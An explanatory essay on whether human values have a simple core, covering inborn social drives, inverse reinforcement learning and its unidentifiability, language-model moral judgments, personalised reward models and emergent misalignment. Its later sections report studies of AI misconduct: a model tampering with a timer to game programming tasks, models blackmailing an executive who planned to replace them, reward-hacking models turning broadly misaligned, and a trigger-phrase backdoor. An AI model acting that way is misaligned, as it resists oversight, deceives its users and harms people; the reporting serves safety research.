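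Punishment is harder to explain this way. A reader of *Social drives 2*, the follow-up on Approval Reward, accepted that people might obey a norm to win approval, but asked why anyone would have started punishing others for breaking a harmless one, such as a rule about clothes. Byrnes answered that people get angry at others who make their lives worse, as when one sister's vote for sushi means the other doesn't get pizza. Everyone then learns that anger at someone is a sign of disliking what they did. A girl who admires someone who loves baggy jeans can therefore show that she shares that taste by getting angry at people in tight ones. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Byrnes had not worked out how the sister's anger arises.

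*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* independently argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and so helped to pass on norms. This supports the general idea but doesn't favour any particular circuit. Byrnes doesn't think one circuit explains all social behaviour. In the discussion of *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he attributes sociopathy largely to weak Sympathy and Approval Reward, and suggests that a sociopath's wish to dominate comes from another drive. He expects dozens of innate drives in all. Even the spider detector may respond to odd patterns that are unrelated to spiders but happened to coincide with danger. So the set of inborn drives may be small compared with the values they generate over a lifetime, yet still contain many details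 that nobody could deduce from a principle.

### Values made of words

Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and machine learning, agrees with much of this but gives inborn drives a smaller role. He proposed in 2023 that human values are mainly concepts people learn from language and culture. In his account, once people have enough food, water and shelter, strong inborn rewards become rare and leave many choices open. People then rely on their idea of what someone in their position should do, which they have learned from those around them much as they learned what a chair is.

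On Millidge's account, rewards become attached to these concepts and spread to similar ones. A villager who thinks loyalty is good and always hears people mention loyalty and revenge together may come to think well of revenge too. Propaganda works the same way. The same process would also explain why people's opinions on unrelated political questions tend to correlate. Millidge concludes that nobody will find a neat moral system underneath human values, although he thinks a learner could compress them a great deal, as it can compress a language.

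Millidge called his proposal speculative and expected many of its details to be wrong. It has particular trouble explaining behaviour that appears before language. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found in 2006 that 18-month-old toddlers, who know few words, will pick up an object that an adult has dropped and hand it back. Rats, which have no words, free trapped companions. Language seems a better explanation of why the villagers think a broken promise shameful than of why they comfort a crying child. If Millidge is right rather than Byrnes, most of the information a value learner needs is in the culture, and an exact description of the hypothalamus would add fairly little.

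### Looking for the circuits

Researchers could test parts of these accounts now. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* suggests finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing where its outputs go, and studying whether each destination carries the signal that a person is present. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of small groups of neurons, many of which nobody has studied closely. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would speed up the search, and Byrnes thinks one is possible within years. The diagram would show which cells connect, but researchers would still have to activate and silence cells to learn what they do.

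The friend-or-enemy signal is the most important target because so much depends on it. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, the neurons he has in mind are still unknown to science. He guesses that they form two groups that suppress each other, like the neurons for hunger and fullness. This could be tested with an existing rat experiment. Julen Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues reported in 2020 that many rats stopped using a lever they had preferred once it gave another rat a shock. Byrnes's theory predicts that if researchers found and activated the "enemy" cells, a rat would start to choose the lever because of the shock. If the rat merely became indifferent to the shock, that would be evidence for a circuit that produces compassion but not spite. Byrnes has found no clear evidence either way on whether rats go out of their way to hurt rats they dislike.

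He also predicts that people whose bodies react weakly to others, such as thrill-seekers, should care more about status relative to compassion, because only strong signals like eye contact would set off the circuit. He had not checked this and doesn't consider it a strong prediction, but questionnaires and skin conductance measurements could test it cheaply.

Studying deaf people who grew up without access to a sign language could help distinguish Byrnes's account from Millidge's. If values are mostly linguistic, these people should lack many of them until they learn to sign. Byrnes would expect sympathy and the wish for approval to develop anyway. Sarma and Hay suggest investigating the mammalian part of human values by having a machine infer goals separately from videos of people and videos of other mammals, then comparing the results. Similar results would support a shared core, unless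 the machine had mistakenly attributed human motives to the animals.

To confirm that acquired values follow from the drives, someone would have to build the generator, run it and get something like human values out. None of these experiments would do that. Byrnes is confident about the division between learning and steering, but he calls his accounts of particular social instincts speculative and oversimplified at best.

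### Running the generator again

Suppose someone shows that the inborn drives can be described in 258 pages. A machine given those pages would have the program but not its inputs. The circuits respond to faces, voices, hunger and pain, so they need a body that supplies these signals. They also need years of childhood, in which a hungry child comes to see whoever brings food as a friend, and a society that approves of some things and not others. A machine that never gets hungry and learns mainly from text could run the same circuits and come to care about something no person has ever wanted.

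Byrnes hopes that understanding human social instincts will help people design AI that cares about human welfare, and *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* presents reverse-engineering those instincts as one path towards safe AI. But he does not claim that giving a machine Approval Reward would definitely make it safe. A designer would have to decide which parts of a human childhood matter and find substitutes for them, without knowing in advance which omissions would change the result.

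A value learner could instead simulate the villagers' development. It would need a record of each villager's upbringing, which is far longer than the genome and mostly lost. Even a perfect simulation of an average childhood in the village would produce the values of an additional villager, not those of the existing villagers.

A short account of the drives would be more useful as a starting guess, as Sarma and Hay intended. The machine could use it to predict that the injured man's brother will probably be angry at the copy if the copy has the dead man's face and voice, and much less angry if it is a silent box. The machine would still have to ask the villagers whether he may act on that anger.

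## What human choices can reveal about human values

A machine can't ask people about everything, and people can't always say what they want. It could learn much more by watching them. But even if human values have a simple core, watching people will reveal it only if the machine can tell which values an action expresses. People don't always do what they want, because they misjudge the odds and lose their tempers.

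### From choices to a reward function

The main technical method for inferring wants from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine starts with a reward function and learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. The function is easy to write for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw) but much harder to write for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The inverse method starts from people's actions and works back to a reward function that would explain them. Economists estimate consumers' preferences in a similar way, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields have arrived at closely related mathematics.

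The method needs a record of what people did and a model of the situation they were in. The model specifies the possible states of the world, the options in each state, how likely each option is to lead to each next state, and how much less people value later rewards.

A machine could instead copy the villagers without inferring what they want. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes imitation as effective when data is abundant and new situations resemble the old ones. A reward function might also work in unfamiliar situations. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which had taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past sales gave little evidence of how people would respond to a lower tax. Researchers used Danish drivers' existing choices to infer what they wanted, then calculated what would happen under other taxes.

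Because people don't always choose the best option, the usual assumption is that they choose better options more often. If Q(a) is the value of option a, including the rewards it is likely to lead to later, the probability of choosing it is

P(a) = e^(βQ(a)) ÷ the sum of e^(βQ) over all the options.

The number β measures how reliably a person chooses the better option. If sharing her grain is worth 2 to a villager and keeping it is worth 1, she shares half the time when β is 0, 73 per cent of the time when β is 1, and 95 per cent when β is 3. Researchers call a person who chooses this way noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. The machine looks for the reward function that makes her recorded choices most probable.

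The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The assumption that people's choices roughly serve their goals suits travellers fairly well, since most of them want to reach their destination and know roughly how to get there. The resulting reward function had 360 million parameters, so the method can succeed at a narrow task without finding anything like a simple core.

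### Rewards that choices cannot tell apart

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The basic difficulty they identified is that a great many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The most trivial, as *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out, gives zero to everything. Under that reward no action is better than any other, so it fits whatever a person does, kind or cruel.

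Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed behaviour stand out most from the alternatives. Noisy rationality gives another way to reject a reward function that is zero everywhere, because it predicts that someone who values nothing will choose at random. If a villager shares her grain 73 times out of 100, random choice is a poor explanation. But this argument assumes that indifferent people have no habits, so a villager who shared from habit alone would look as if she cared.

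Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward and halving β changes neither the probabilities nor which outcomes a person prefers. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which differences between reward functions would remain even with unlimited data, and which of them matter for a given purpose.

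One harmless difference between reward functions is when they give the reward. Suppose a villager walks to the well and carries water home. One function gives her 10 points for bringing the water home. Another gives her 4 for reaching the well and 6 for returning with water, but subtracts 4 if she returns without any. If she doesn't discount later rewards, every round trip earns the same total under both functions. Her choices can't show which is correct, and a machine that only has to fetch water can use either.

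Other differences between reward functions matter as soon as the world changes. Some events were impossible when people made their choices, and according to Skalse and colleagues, a reward function can assign any value to these without affecting what it predicts. Running a copy of the dead man was impossible then, so reward functions that differ about the copy's debts can fit the village's history equally well. Watching the same people in several different tasks removes some ambiguity, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch found for noisily rational agents in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, but only if the tasks are possible.

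### Opposite values, same behaviour

All these results assume that the machine knows how people turn their values into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017; final version 2018), Armstrong and Mindermann asked what happens when it doesn't.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is everything that turns wants into actions, including skill, false beliefs and bad temper, so p(R) is the person's behaviour. They assume that the machine has already been given what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation can't help. The machine then has to split this behaviour into p and R.

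Suppose a villager's daughter disobeys him on twenty of thirty evenings, and he shouts at her each time. On the other ten she obeys, and he speaks gently. The table gives five pairs that would produce exactly this behaviour.

| What he values | How he acts on it |
|---|---|
| Kindness | Acts on it when she obeys, but loses his temper and does the opposite when she doesn't |
| Control over her | Shouts when it will restore his control, and otherwise has no need to |
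| Unkindness | Does the opposite of what he wants when she obeys, but acts on it when she doesn't |
| Nothing | Has fixed habits that don't depend on his values |
| Shouting when she disobeys and gentleness when she obeys | Always does what he values most at that moment |

The man who values unkindness is the exact negative of the man who values kindness. To construct him, Armstrong and Mindermann define a planner −p, which reverses the sign of any reward function before passing it to p. If −p receives −R, the minus signs cancel and the result is again p(R). Applying the same reversal to the last row gives a man who always does whatever he likes least.

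Any reward function can fit the thirty evenings, because the planner might not use it, as with the man who values nothing. A neighbour would take only the first two rows seriously because of what she knows about people, but the thirty evenings alone don't rule out the other rows.

A machine would treat the family very differently depending on which explanation it accepted. If it decided that the man values kindness, it might remind him to step outside when he gets angry. If it decided that he values control, it might help him frighten the girl into obeying sooner. A machine that assumed noisy rationality would probably conclude that he values control, or at least that he likes shouting, since he shouts twice as often as he speaks gently. Each time he failed to live up to his own values, it would become more confident that he didn't hold them.

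Caution doesn't remove the risk. Suppose outcomes for the man range from −1 to 1 on his true reward function, and the machine can't tell whether that function is R or −R. If it cautiously aims for 0, it falls 1 short of the best outcome in either case, which is half the worst possible shortfall of 2. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that whatever a machine does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

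### Why simplicity does not pick out the truth

Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest of the theories that fit the evidence, as scientists usually do, is not enough to find the right values. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the man would do is 1,000,000 bits long. Any planner and reward function that together fit his behaviour can be turned into such a program by adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward function. If that instruction takes 100 bits, no fitting pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits. A programmer can also build false pairs from the million-bit program. To describe the man as valuing nothing, she adds an instruction to ignore the reward and run the program. To describe him as valuing whatever he does, she writes a reward function that gives 1 to the action the program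 would choose and 0 to every other action. If each addition takes 100 bits, these false pairs are 1,000,100 bits long, at most 200 bits longer than any true pair.

However, even small differences in length can matter, because a common way to apply the principle is to halve an explanation's weight for each extra bit. An advantage of ten bits then means odds of 1,024 to 1. For a pair and its negative, the advantage may depend on the programming language. A language with a short command for finding the largest number in a list, but none for finding the smallest, would favour explanations in which people pursue their values over ones in which they thwart them. The method would reach the right answer for most people, but only because of the language's design.

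For the other false pairs, an advantage of 200 bits would be decisive if the true pair were as short as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is probably much longer, because it contains information that behaviour doesn't. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true pair would have to specify how much of each offer came from wanting the chocolate and how much from the irrelevant number. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. A full account of someone's values and mistakes therefore depends partly on who judges which choices are mistakes.

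These arguments are mostly qualitative, and Armstrong and Mindermann call their conclusion a conjecture about the planner and reward function together. A person could have a very short reward function and a very long planner that contained all her biases, so the conjecture could be true even if human values have a simple core. But the machine couldn't find that core by looking for the shortest reward function, because the shortest one gives zero to everything. Looking for the shortest planner would fail too, since it would lead to the man who always does what he values most at that moment.

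The shortest program for a villager's behaviour might even include the true core as one step. A machine that found this program would have found the core, but would still need a reason to treat that step, rather than some other part of the program, as what the villager values.

### Regret, shared psychology and brains

Suppose the man apologises to his daughter each morning and asks his sister to take her on evenings when he is tired. This is good evidence that he values kindness if people usually mean what they say when they are calm and take precautions against things they don't want to do. Without such assumptions, the apology could also be explained by a desire for control, since he might apologise to keep her from running away. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn against simply accepting people's own accounts of their values, since these can change with the order of the questions.

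People constantly judge each other's motives, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation and simplicity alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern what counts as a value and what counts as a mistake. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

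The shared assumptions in the village probably include that parents usually love their children and that angry people do things they later regret. Designers could take such assumptions from psychology, from evolutionary theories of parental care, or from the human writing that language models learn from. Any general assumption will be wrong about some people. For example, a machine that treated all violence as loss of control would misunderstand a man who beats his son because he thinks a good father should.

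Brain data might help to distinguish people who behave alike but want different things. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one possible hand of Bob's can beat, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet, either because she wants his money or because she wants to win his affection by letting him take hers. If her decision process calculates from the cards that she will probably win, and she calls because of that, she wants the money. If it calculates from Bob's confidence that she will probably lose, and she still calls, she wants his affection.

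Alice's programmer has labelled each variable. To read the man's brain in the same way, researchers would have to work out what its activity represents. If they found that he began planning to shout before his daughter had done anything wrong, that would suggest what Wrangham calls proactive aggression, and so favour control as the explanation. A sudden burst of activity in the circuits for rage would favour the explanation that he lost his temper. But someone would still have to decide that his wishes when calm are his values and that his wishes when angry are a mistake.

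### Combining kinds of evidence

Besides learning from people's everyday actions, machines can ask people to compare two outcomes, correct a mistake or demonstrate a task, and each kind of feedback may remove ambiguity that another leaves. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot requests extra demonstrations that target something it may have misunderstood. The paper assumes that people keep the same values but attend to different things in the targeted demonstrations, so it gives each set of demonstrations its own measure of reliability. The man might handle a broken jug badly on a normal evening but much better when asked to show how he would like to handle it.

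Designers can also supply an example of bad behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a method that learns from several imperfect people. It selects the reward function that ranks them furthest above a baseline the designers know or assume to be much worse. This would help to rule out the man who values unkindness, if everyone agreed that another parent in the village was far crueller.

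None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Answering a question is also an action, so a planner that reversed every value could reverse the answers too. The extra evidence helps because researchers assume that people's answers are roughly reliable, or that the baseline is worse.

### Learning how people go wrong

Another reply is that a machine could learn people's typical mistakes along with their values. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student has made the common mistake of underestimating how long work will take. A machine that instead attributed the delay to a weakness for immediate pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft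 so that the student could do more of it.

Shah and colleagues assume that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that people are close to rational or that the machine is given information about what they want in some of the tasks. The man in the village clearly wants his fishing nets whole. If he also tears them when he is angry, that is evidence that anger makes him act against his own values, and the machine could use that to interpret his shouting. But mending nets and raising a daughter may not be similar enough for this to work, and Shah and colleagues expect people to have different biases in different kinds of task.

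In their simulations, learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But they represented the planner with a neural network, and its inaccuracies outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

A known bias can even help a machine learn what a person values. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a dangerous hole with rewards near it. A rational person avoids the hole whatever the rewards, so her path doesn't reveal which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she likes more, so a machine that knew she was an optimist would learn more from her than from the rational person.

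More recent work tries to identify more precisely when people go wrong. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises methods that give less weight to every answer from a situation in which people tend to be biased. A machine using such a method would give less weight to every evening when the daughter disobeyed, even if the man was furious but managed to speak gently. The evenings when he managed this might be the best evidence of what he values.

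People also change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods of this kind assumed a person's way of acting was fixed, and it instead models the person as still learning. Suppose the man shouts on twenty evenings this month but only two in the same month next year. He may be learning to control his temper, or he may want obedience and shout less because his daughter is now afraid of him.

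### When watching is not enough

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Observation to Intervention* that some biases cannot be detected from choices alone. They model a person who repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the results. Suppose a villager's favourite fishing spot gives her a fish on half of all days, and she misremembers 40 per cent of the empty days as successes. She then believes that the spot works 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70 per cent of the time. Her choices will follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased villager whose spot really works 70 per cent of the time. A machine that sees where they fish but not what they catch can only guess which of them is biased.

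Confirmation bias is different, because it makes people dismiss bad results more readily when they are already confident. Biechy and colleagues showed that a machine could detect this bias by secretly emptying the villager's nets. If it did so for long enough, an unbiased villager would abandon the spot, while a sufficiently confident biased one would keep returning. It is still unknown whether the machine could detect the bias just by watching. For biases that don't depend on confidence, interfering may not help.

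The test assumes that both villagers want fish and learn from experience in a specified way. A villager who went there for the view would also keep returning after a month of empty nets, and the machine would wrongly conclude that she was biased. So the test can identify one kind of mistake when the machine already knows what people want. It would also be hard to justify with the shouting man, since the equivalent experiment might involve making his daughter disobey him. Biechy and colleagues describe a milder version that never overrides a person's choices, but it still makes some of those choices fail.

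### What the theorem does not show

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour and a preference for simplicity are not enough to identify a person's values, even with unlimited data. It doesn't rule out that people have real values or that someone could discover them. It also doesn't limit prediction, because every pair in the table predicts the man's behaviour perfectly. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with physics. If two theories of gravity made identical predictions, engineers could use either one and never regret it. But pairs that predict the man's behaviour equally well can differ on whether he values kindness or unkindness, and a machine that has to help him must use the right one.

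The theorem also leaves open whether human values are simple, since the false pairs would fit whether the true reward function was one line long or a thousand pages. It also leaves open how many assumptions a machine would need. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions would be enough and that the machine could learn the rest from data. If designers told the machine that people usually try to get what they want, that single bit of information would distinguish the man who values kindness from his exact negative. The machine would need much more information about anger, and perhaps about this particular man, to distinguish lost temper from a wish for control.

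## What language models and preference data show

A language model is a program that learns to predict text. People have written a great deal about anger, regret and raising daughters, and to predict what they write about a shouting father, a model has to learn much of what they assume about him. Language models therefore provide evidence about acquired values that earlier writers on the complexity of values did not have. Researchers can ask a model about thousands of cases, compare its answers with people's, and examine the internal numbers that produce its answers.

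### Barnett's challenge

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that human values had turned out easier to represent than some researchers had feared. GPT-4, released by OpenAI that year, gave sensible answers to most ethical questions and usually did what its users meant, even when they had asked for something slightly different. Barnett thought this should make researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky and Soares, more optimistic. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, a man wishes for his mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and the wish comes true by throwing her out of it. GPT-4 could have inferred from the same wish that he also wanted her to be unharmed.

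Barnett separated the task of specifying a function that ranks outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would from the task of getting a machine to pursue the outcomes ranked highly. He thought MIRI had called both tasks hard and that GPT-4 came close to completing the first. He did not claim that MIRI had expected machines to keep misunderstanding people. A machine could understand human values and still lie about them or stay silent, but GPT-4 gave its judgments openly, so developers could use them, for example to score another machine's behaviour during training.

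Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that a superintelligent machine could predict what people would approve of. He meant the complexity-of-value thesis to be about what designers have to get into a machine's preferences. A good goal contains a lot of detail, and a machine can know every detail and still pursue something else. In his view, better prediction does little to solve the harder problem of making the machine pursue that goal.

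Others in the discussion asked whether GPT-4 had made a short description of human values possible, since a designer could now just write "ask GPT what is good". One critic answered that an instruction to telephone a random stranger and ask the same question would be just as short, and that nobody would find it reassuring. A supporter of Barnett replied that a stranger would lack context and think too slowly, whereas a language model could be part of the machine and follow all its reasoning. This is a good argument that the model would be more useful than a stranger, but it doesn't show that human values have a short description, because the instruction is short only if someone has already built GPT-4.

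A trained model sets an upper limit on the complexity of the judgments it reproduces. If a model with 14 billion parameters, at two bytes each, judges everyday cases as people do, those judgments can be described in at most 28 billion bytes. That is 36 times the size of the human genome, and most of it must concern things other than values, such as grammar and geography. The limit is far too high to show that values are simple. Barnett later wrote that he cared less about this point than about developers now having a representation of human values they could use.

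Soares thought Barnett was looking at the wrong part of the problem. He argued that it is easy to know that a woman in labour needs an ambulance, but much harder to find a goal that stays good when a very powerful machine pursues it. A model may answer dilemmas as well as a person does and still be unable to find such a goal. Barnett replied that if people can find such goals, even if it takes long deliberation, then a model that reasons nearly as well as people should be nearly as good at finding them.

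One reader noticed that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant what people say when asked, which is close to acquired values. MIRI meant what people would want after idealised reflection, which is close to endorsed values. GPT-4 could be strong evidence that a machine can learn the first kind from text, but weak evidence about the second.

### Good answers and bad conduct

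Later research partly supports Barnett on everyday judgments. In 2023, Danica Dillion and her colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between an earlier OpenAI model's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's average ratings. In 2025, Dillion and others reported that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on moral dilemmas as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist".

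The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the scenarios ranged from harmless acts to terrible ones and a model could score highly by getting the obvious differences right. Where the choice is close, models behave less like people. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found in 2025 that several models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, and that most were biased towards answering "no". Such a model might answer "no" both when a villager asks whether to report her brother's theft and when she asks whether to keep quiet about it, which in a person would suggest having no view about the theft.

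Some evidence also supports Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting what people approve of and acting on that prediction. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for instance by tampering with the timer that measured its program's speed. METR asked the model ten times whether the user had wanted this, and it answered "no" every time.

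In another 2025 study, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models control of email at invented companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway, which shows that a model can produce the right moral judgment and act against it. Explicit instructions not to do such things reduced one model's rate from 96 to 37 per cent. The researchers designed the scenario to leave few other options, so these rates don't show how often a model would attempt blackmail in ordinary use.

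In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar gap between talk and conduct in models that had learned to cheat in training and had then become misaligned more generally. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that standard safety training made such a model behave well in conversations, but it still behaved badly when carrying out tasks. Testing the model only with moral questions would have missed the problem.

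None of this refutes Barnett, who said that GPT-4's judgments would not make a machine care about them. But he also relied on the observation, drawn mostly from conversation, that GPT-4 generally did what he intended.

### How many components do preferences have?

Barnett treated human judgment as something one model could represent for everybody. But people disagree, and patterns in their disagreements might reveal a simple structure that an average would hide. Developers already collect suitable data when they ask people to choose between pairs of chatbot answers. They use these choices to train a reward model, which gives higher scores to the kinds of answers people prefer.

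An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score whoever is reading it. A low-rank reward model gives each person her own scores, but builds them all from a few shared components. Person u's score for answer y to prompt x is

r_u(x, y) = w_u1 φ_1(x, y) + w_u2 φ_2(x, y) + … + w_uK φ_K(x, y).

Each φ is a component that scores answers the same way for everyone, and each w is the weight person u puts on it. The number of components, K, is much smaller than the number of people. The probability that person u prefers one answer to another is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)), where d is u's score for the first answer minus u's score for the second. This is the noisy rationality of the previous section, with two options and β set to 1.

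Suppose there are two components, brevity and warmth. A curt answer scores 2 for brevity and 0 for warmth, and a kind but longer one scores 0 and 1. If a reader weights brevity at 0.9 and warmth at 0.1, the curt answer gets 1.8 and the kind one 0.1, and the probability that she prefers the curt one is 85 per cent. If the weights are reversed, the totals are 0.2 and 0.9, and the probability falls to 33 per cent.

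*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) and *LoRe* (2025) use this approach. Once a system has learned the components from many people, it needs only a few examples from a new user to estimate her weights. If human preferences have this form, a value learner could learn a new person's preferences quickly.

The evidence for it is weaker than it first seemed. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found an error in the published code for *LoRe*. The code stored each preferred answer as ordinary text but each rejected answer as a list, so the system could recognise rejected answers by their added brackets and quotation marks. When they corrected the formatting, LoRe's accuracy on new pairs fell from about 98 per cent to about 59 per cent, no better than the general-purpose reward model LoRe started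 from.

They then tested their own version, which splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation. If personal differences matter, setting all the deviations to zero should make predictions worse. They used two large collections of choices between chatbot answers. The test included 200 English-speaking users from Community Alignment, which covers five countries. These users had typically judged about 225 pairs each. It also included 1,029 users from PRISM, whose participants came from 75 countries, with about 15 test pairs per user.

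On Community Alignment, the general-purpose reward model predicted 64 per cent of choices correctly and the new version about 67 per cent. The gain was about the same with 1, 5, 8, 10 or 20 components. Setting the personal deviations to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For 60 new users, learning personal weights from five choices lowered accuracy by about one percentage point compared with treating them like everyone else. The personal part did not reliably help on PRISM either.

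Eldagla and colleagues checked that their method could find personal preferences when they existed. In a population of 60 invented users with strongly conflicting tastes, a single shared direction predicted 52 per cent of choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91 per cent. When they planted opposing preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. So a fault in the method probably doesn't fully explain why they found no strong differences among real users. Those users may still have had weaker personal preferences, or ones the method couldn't represent. A third of the choices on Community Alignment remained unpredicted. Some may have been careless clicks, and others may have depended on details of a person's values that no small set of weights could capture.

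The participants were choosing between answers from a chatbot, and the shared direction mostly reflected what makes such answers good. Eldagla and colleagues compared it with eleven named concepts. After they removed what the original reward model already contained, the direction was still related to confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity and formatting. People could agree completely about formatting and still disagree about revenge, so the shared direction doesn't show that human values have one dimension.

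### Schwartz's map

In a 1992 study, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz asked people about their values more directly. He had people in 20 countries, mostly teachers and students, rate 56 items such as wealth, obedience and true friendship as guiding principles in their lives. He then mapped the items, placing two close together if people who rated one highly also tended to rate the other highly.

The items formed a rough circle, which Schwartz divided into ten values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Neighbouring values are compatible, and opposite values tend to conflict. The circle therefore has two main dimensions. One runs between openness to change and conservation, and the other between self-enhancement, which includes power and achievement, and self-transcendence, which includes benevolence and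 concern for everyone. Researchers have since found similar maps in dozens of countries.

The number of dimensions is much better established than the number of values. The circle has no natural gaps, and in 2012 Schwartz and his colleagues divided it into nineteen values instead of ten. But two dimensions may be too few for some purposes, since questionnaires based on Curry's theory of morality as cooperation suggest that people's values vary independently in seven areas.

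In 2001, Schwartz and Anat Bardi found that people in different countries also rank the ten values similarly. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism usually come near the top, and power, tradition and stimulation near the bottom. Like the chatbot data, this suggests that people have much in common and that their differences follow a fairly simple pattern. The two kinds of study can find different numbers of dimensions without conflicting, because someone's position on Schwartz's map may barely affect which of two recipes she prefers.

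### Few dimensions, long descriptions

Even if two dimensions described all the differences between people's values, the values themselves could still be very complex. Suppose everyone in a town owns a copy of the same telephone directory. The copies don't differ, so their variation has no dimensions, but each one lists thousands of numbers. If half the people cross out the plumbers, the copies vary along one dimension, and each still lists thousands of numbers.

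The components of the low-rank formula contain the same kind of hidden complexity. Each φ is a single symbol, but *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes the components as functions that a neural network computes. With eight components, the personal weights of the 200 users from Community Alignment total 1,600 numbers, while the language model that Eldagla and colleagues used to process the answers has about eight billion parameters.

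Schwartz's map relies on human understanding in a similar way. If a villager rates loyalty 6 and wealth 2, a machine can't use those ratings without prior information about what loyalty requires. Two villagers could give identical ratings to all 56 items and still disagree about whether the dead man's copy owes the grain.

These studies are still encouraging for one part of value learning, adapting to a new person. If people differ in only a few ways, a machine that has learned the shared part of their values can adapt quickly. But we can't infer from the number of ways people differ how long the shared part takes to learn.

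### Training on insecure code

Other research examines how a model's judgments are connected. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found a case where training a model to behave badly in one area had a large effect on its behavior in others. The effect should have been small if the model had stored its moral knowledge as separate facts.

Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Its answers sometimes included praise for dictators, recommendations to commit crimes or claims that machines should enslave people. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

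They used another language model to rate every answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values and, separately, for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for values and above 50 for coherence, which excluded nonsense. By this measure, 20 per cent of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6 per cent of the answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The 6 per cent figure is a better guide to how general the change was, because the eight questions were ones that showed the effect clearly. Most answers from even this model were acceptable or incoherent.

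The controls suggest that the code itself did not cause the misalignment. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for educational purposes. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase. That model was misaligned only when the phrase was present, so ordinary tests would have missed the problem.

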